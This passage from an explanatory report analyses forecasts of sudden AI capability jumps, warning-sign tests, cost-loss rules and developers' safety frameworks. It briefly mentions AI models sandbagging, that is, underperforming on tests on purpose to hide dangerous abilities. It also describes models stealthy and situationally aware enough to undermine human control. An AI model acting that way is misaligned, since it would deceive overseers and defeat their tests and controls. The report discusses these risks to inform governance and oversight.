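The two explanations can also be combined. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. The evidence therefore favours some acceleration but doesn't rule out a jump as well. It also concerns general ability at one company, so it doesn't show what happened to security skills.

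Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic allowed METR to share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Forecasts of the acceleration itself

AI also seems to have sped up AI research more than expected. Mowshowitz reports that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI is currently progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. If that is right, the speedup is well above Greenblatt's range.

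Lifland and colleagues, who include creators of *AI 2027*, call this acceleration "very unexpected" and say it is five months ahead of their scenario. Before METR's report, the most bullish of them gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would exist before 2029. They all now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The new forecast is untested and depends heavily on an estimate of the speedup in overall progress, which could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

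### The autumn 2026 records

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, so a single test that has run out of hard questions affects it less. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 points. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record with 169. At the index's recent pace of about 14 points a year, a gap in points converts into months as follows:

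months of progress = 12 × points ÷ 14

Five points therefore equal about 4.3 months of progress at the trend's rate. Only part of this gap between the two records is a lead over the trend, because the trend itself rises by about 1.2 points a month. If the two models came out two months apart and GPT-6 Astra was exactly on trend, a new record of about 171.3 would also have been on trend. Fable 5.2 would then be 2.7 points ahead of the trend, or a little over two months.

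This is a much smaller surprise than Mythos Preview's seven months in security skills. A forecast that allowed for three months of error on either side of the trend would have included it, even without any warning sign. About a week later, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched the record. Because two companies reached the same level, the result is unlikely to be a fluke in one model's score, but it could reflect either a small jump or a slightly faster trend.

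METR's chart of Anthropic's models, which uses a related index, shows a steeper recent trend of about 29 points a year. dprkay notes that a gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points is only three weeks of progress at that pace. It would be about six weeks at 14 points a year.

### Test results and ordinary work

A forecast can correctly predict how well AI will do on a test but not how well it will do the work that the test is supposed to represent. METR's time-horizon tasks have clear instructions and can usually be checked automatically, while most jobs require more background knowledge and have less definite goals. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

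*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

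Some gap is unsurprising, because METR itself expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work. Naam's more serious point is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If growth stays that slow, extending METR's trend will predict too early a date for when models can do long projects at these companies, even if the trend on METR's own tasks holds.

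## How developers and regulators could act on warning signs and on probabilities

A developer or regulator doesn't need to be sure that a dangerous jump is coming before taking a precaution. The precaution only has to cost less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. This is the cost-loss rule. If p is the probability of the event, C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting would avoid, one should act when:

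p > C ÷ L

If a precaution costs 1 and avoids a loss of 1,000, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above 0.1%. In the earlier false-alarm calculation, the chance of a large earthquake after the invented signal was only 0.16%, too low to justify evacuating a city. But 0.16% of 1,000 is 1.6, so the signal justifies a precaution that costs 1, though not one that costs 10. On an ordinary day the chance is 0.01%, and neither precaution is worthwhile.

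Over a million days with 100 large earthquakes, the total costs are:

| What the city does | If the precaution costs 1 | If it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Acts after every signal | 70,075 | 520,750 |
| Acts every day | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

With the cheap precaution, the signal cuts the city's total cost by about 30%, even though more than 99% of the alarms are false.

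L is only the loss that the precaution prevents. If the cheap precaution prevented only half the damage, the threshold would double to 0.2% and the alarm would no longer justify the precaution. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting wanted officials to base alert thresholds on costs and benefits like these, including less tangible benefits such as psychological preparedness.

For AI, p has to be the chance of harm, which is smaller than the chance of a jump. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Suppose a jump in hacking ability has a 20% chance of happening next year and, if it happens, a 5% chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The chance of the loss is 1%, so a precaution that would prevent it is worth up to $10 million.

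The 5% is much harder to estimate than the 20%. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, still recommended quantifying the expected harm from dangerous capabilities where possible, as nuclear safety and aviation do.

The rule also gives different results depending on who applies it. A developer pays most of the cost of delaying a model but may bear only a small part of the harm. If it would bear a tenth of the $1 billion loss, it has a financial reason to spend no more than $1 million on a precaution worth $10 million to society. This is a good reason not to let developers alone set the thresholds.

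### Sharing information before a red line

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue for using precursors in AI governance. They start from "red lines", levels of risk that are unacceptable without adequate safeguards, and propose breaking each dangerous capability down into precursory capabilities that models would probably gain first. Developers would agree on these and sort them into zones by how close they are to the red line. In cybersecurity, for instance, an early zone might include finding software flaws with expert help, and a later one attacking a small network without help.

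Pistillo and Stix recommend that developers report a precursory capability as soon as their own tests reveal it, before they release the model. Developers would send the reports to government AI safety institutes, which would protect the information more strictly as models approached a red line, and classify it if necessary. Institutes in different countries would also share the information with each other.

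At the time, none of the voluntary agreements they reviewed between AI companies and governments required companies to share such information before release. OpenAI began releasing GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published the model's risk scores on 8 August, about twelve weeks later.

The cost-loss rule supports this proposal. Sharing a test result is much less of a burden than delaying a model, so even a small chance that danger is approaching can justify sharing. A precursory capability can therefore be useful without being a diagnostic precursor.

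However, the zones give a warning only if models pass through them in order and someone tests the models along the way. In Liu, Sun and colleagues' experiments on the order of learning, 22 of 76 combined skills appeared before at least one of their components. Those skills were simple, but a model might also cross a red line while still failing a test from an earlier zone. A large new model could also pass through several zones between tests.

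### Warning-sign tests in developers' frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework describing which capabilities they consider dangerous and how they will respond. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, has the most explicit system of warning signs. It defines Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protections. Staff use "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to a CCL. They also set an "alert threshold" below it, meant to flag any model that might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. After an alert, they study the risk with internal and external experts and prepare a response.

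The April update added Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks that may arise below a CCL. They resemble Pistillo and Stix's zones. A model reaches one of these levels when it is stealthy enough and aware enough of its situation that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

If a model triggers an alert but turns out to be far from the CCL, Google may move the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the test was too easy. But a threshold low enough to catch real cases will also produce some false alarms, and a company that raised it after every one would gradually lose its warning time.

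OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate ones.

For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI uses the High threshold as a warning sign for the Critical one. A model reaches High if its help is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI says that by then it must have made significant progress on the security and safety research that the Critical level will require. This is sensible, because such work takes too long to leave until the more dangerous capability has arrived.

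OpenAI would recognise the Critical level by either of two signs. The "leading indicator" is a superhuman AI researcher. The "lagging indicator" is AI models improving by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, so it can only confirm an acceleration that is well under way.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold, but at twice the normal rate of progress. The normal rate is the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the doubling and that progress will accelerate further. Anthropic revised this definition in July and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's October estimate, for example, ranges from 1.3 to 3 times an earlier rate, which is too wide to show whether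 the company had reached such a threshold.

### The warning about Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI acted on a warning sign from tests of Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. After several days of testing, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical level of hacking ability. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, and that it had voluntarily informed the White House.

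According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller experiments. It was responding both to the Astra tests and to a separate security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Some work on Astra continued under stricter controls. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded from further tests that the model did meet the Critical threshold.

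The first tests gave OpenAI about three and a half extra weeks before it reached a firm conclusion. But they measured a model that already existed, so this was early detection, not a prediction of a jump. One correct alarm also can't show how often such tests would raise false alarms or miss a dangerous model.

### Margins for surprise

Developers can also leave a buffer in case a jump comes without warning, by testing at fixed intervals or acting while a model is still some distance below a dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a sixfold buffer in its testing method. In October 2024 the company replaced this with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's abilities. It said "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to determine how large the buffer should be.

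That explanation is honest, but uncertainty about how large a margin should be is usually a reason to make it larger. Structural engineers don't remove a safety factor because they are unsure how strong an earthquake will be. An informal estimate could still be safer than a fixed buffer if it were conservative enough, though outsiders would find it harder to check.

In the same update, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments. An assessment was now due when effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, had grown fourfold, or after six months of improvements made after pre-training, up from three. The company said that testing more often had left its teams too little time to improve their methods. Under the current policy, it publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, regardless of how much compute has grown.

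An interval measured in compute gets shorter when progress speeds up, but one measured in months does not. In an example in its policy, Anthropic imagines effective compute growing ninefold in a normal year and 81-fold in a year of doubled progress:

| | Normal progress | Doubled progress |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute per year | 9 times | 81 times |
| Time for it to grow fourfold | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
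| Growth in six months | 3 times | 9 times |

A six-month interval would therefore allow three times as much growth between reports if progress doubled. Anthropic partly makes up for this with extra reports. It must publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those already analysed. It must also do so within 30 days of deciding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks from automated research or from acting against Anthropic's intentions.

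Even a fourfold interval between assessments may be too long for some warning signs. The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues gave warning of jumps that came at 1.9 to 4.3 times the training compute, depending on the test. At 1.9 times, the sign and the jump could both occur between two assessments. Developers should base the interval on the shortest useful warning, and assess more often if they don't know how long that is.

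Google sets no fixed interval of this kind. Its alert thresholds must leave enough margin to last until the next full assessment, and it may lower them or test more often if the rate of progress suggests that its "safety buffer is no longer adequate". This combines a warning sign with a margin, but it depends on Google noticing the faster progress in time. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind also planned to assess the likelihood of an exceptional increase in capabilities before and during training, where appropriate. The current framework provides for tests on various checkpoints but ties full assessments to external releases. Google does one before first releasing a new frontier model, and another before releasing a later version if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case that the risks were acceptable.

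OpenAI leaves a safety margin by treating a model as dangerous when the company is "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached". Under the cost-loss rule, this is reasonable when the possible harm is very large. OpenAI also treats the abilities a model shows in tests as a minimum, because users may later find ways to get more from it.

OpenAI has also given up a safety margin in its release policy. Fortune (2025) reported that before April 2025, the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk. It now allows the release of high-risk models with adequate safeguards, and might release a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

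Anthropic has also made some of its commitments depend on competitors. Until February 2026 it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now says that stopping alone could leave the least careful developers to set the pace, and it promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead. It also no longer specifies fixed lists of safeguards for future capability levels, because it found them too rigid.

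GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is positive about the new reports and argues that it is better for a company to be honest about constraints than to maintain commitments it won't follow. But it notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and warns that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

These exceptions matter because a warning sign is useless if the developer can always cite a rival as a reason not to act on it. At a meeting in July 2026, the European Union's AI Office told developers to rely on such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

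Developers can take other precautions without a warning or an agreement with competitors. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes safeguards that OpenAI published on 18 November for every stage from training to release. The company trains models in environments without internet access, and it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being told to.

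### The European Union's forecasting duty

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) says that developers who sign the code must forecast when their models will reach a higher level of risk. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts adherence to the code as a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

Signatories must divide each major risk into measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimates may be "time ranges or probability distributions", and signatories may draw on surveys and forecasts made with other companies. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties, and give the AI Office an unredacted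 copy of the framework containing the estimates.

This duty requires developers to forecast, but it lets them leave out how confident they are, which can make their forecasts impossible to score properly. Suppose a developer expects to reach the next tier "between mid-2027 and the end of 2028" and reaches it in March 2027. That would be a serious error if the developer was 95% sure of its range, but normal if it was 50% sure. The AI Office could instead ask for the dates by which the developer sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the tier.

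It could then check calibration across companies. Suppose twelve developers each made forecasts for four risks, and all 48 forecasts gave a 20% chance of reaching the next tier within a year. About ten of the 48 cases should then reach it. Even with perfect calibration and independent outcomes, the number would usually be between 4 and 15. The real range would be wider, because faster progress tends to affect every company at once.

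Signatories to the code also choose "trigger points" for quick tests for warning signs, based, for example, on time, training compute or stages of development. When they decide whether a risk is acceptable, they add a safety margin that must allow for improvements after the test and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer whose earlier tests missed dangerous abilities should therefore use a larger margin.

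A forecast can also trigger action under the code. If a developer can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures before proceeding, even if the risk is still acceptable. The code doesn't define "soon" or specify how probable the change has to be, so two developers with the same forecast could respond differently.

### When a warning sign stays silent

People may relax when an expected warning sign doesn't appear, which can be more dangerous than having no sign to watch for. Under a 1978 law, Japan spent decades preparing for an announcement that the Tokai earthquake was coming, while destructive earthquakes struck elsewhere. The instruments at Parkfield detected nothing significant before the 2004 earthquake. An AI model can also hide a warning sign by deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. OpenAI lists this ability, called "sandbagging",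 among those it is studying.

Defenders of warning signs can reply that a test doesn't have to show that a model is safe. OpenAI treats test results as a minimum estimate of a model's ability, and suggests assuming a cautious upper limit if the model might be sandbagging. In 2024 Anthropic began to require a positive argument that a model was far from a dangerous threshold, not just a failure to find danger in a few preset tests.

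This reply is right in principle but hard to follow under commercial pressure, because a company that wants to release a model will be tempted to treat a test that finds no warning signs as permission. It would help to publish, before testing, how often the test is expected to miss a dangerous model.

### When a probability never changes

The opposite complaint is that a standing probability gives nobody a reason to act today. If the chance of a large jump is 20% every year, a developer can postpone its preparations each month without the forecast ever looking more urgent. Such a forecast would have allowed for Mythos Preview, but browser makers couldn't have used it to predict that new attacks would come in April 2026.

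Many precautions, however, don't have to be taken at a particular time. Developers can isolate their training systems from the internet before any test shows danger, just as builders strengthen a house whether or not an earthquake is near. When a precaution does depend on timing, developers can schedule it in advance, for example at every fourfold increase in compute.

A constant probability is a weaker argument for expensive measures. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. If that model use costs $100 million a year, the monitoring costs $20 million, and is worthwhile if it reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by at least 2 percentage points. That might be a good permanent expense. Stopping all training would cost far more, and no company could do it every year because of a constant 20% risk, so a pause is justified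 only when something raises the probability.

### Using signals to update a base rate

Warning signs and hazard estimates can work together in one system. A forecaster starts with a base rate, the usual chance of the event, and changes it after each test. If the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, then after a signal:

new odds = old odds × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

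The hit rate is the share of dangerous models that set off the signal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other models that do. If there is no signal, she multiplies the old odds by (1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate) instead.

Suppose 10% of new models cross a dangerous threshold, and a test flags 80% of those models and 10% of the others. If a model crosses the threshold when its developer is unprepared, the loss is 1,000. Extra monitoring costs 1, a limited release costs 50 and a pause costs 300, and any one of them would prevent the whole loss. They are therefore worth using when the probability that the model will cross the threshold is above 0.1%, 5% and 30%, respectively.

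| Evidence | Chance that the model is dangerous | Precautions that pass the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 10% | Monitoring or a limited release |
| Test is silent | 2.4% | Monitoring |
| Test gives a signal | 47% | Any of the three |

Monitoring is the cheapest precaution, but it would miss some harm. Each further precaution, such as a pause, is worth adding if its extra cost is less than the expected harm that would remain after the cheaper ones.

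In this example, a silent test reduces the chance of danger by three-quarters but leaves it far above the threshold for monitoring. Given the base rate, the developer would therefore keep monitoring after a silent test, and would consider a pause after a warning. If only 1% of new models were dangerous, however, a warning would raise the chance to 7.5%, too low to justify a pause.

More signals help only if they add new information. A second independent signal of the same quality would raise the chance from 47% to 88%. But two hacking tests may both flag a model because it is good at programming, in which case the second signal should change the estimate much less.

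Officials could also decide in advance what action to take at each probability, as the earthquake commission advised after L'Aquila. The hardest part would be estimating the hit and false-alarm rates. Developers would have to record every test, including those that gave no warning and those on models that turned out to be harmless. If one company's test had flagged four of five dangerous models, the 95% interval for the hit rate would run from 28% to 99%. If a government institute pooled the results of five such companies and found that 20 of 25 had been flagged, the interval would narrow to 59–93%, provided the tests were similar enough to combine.
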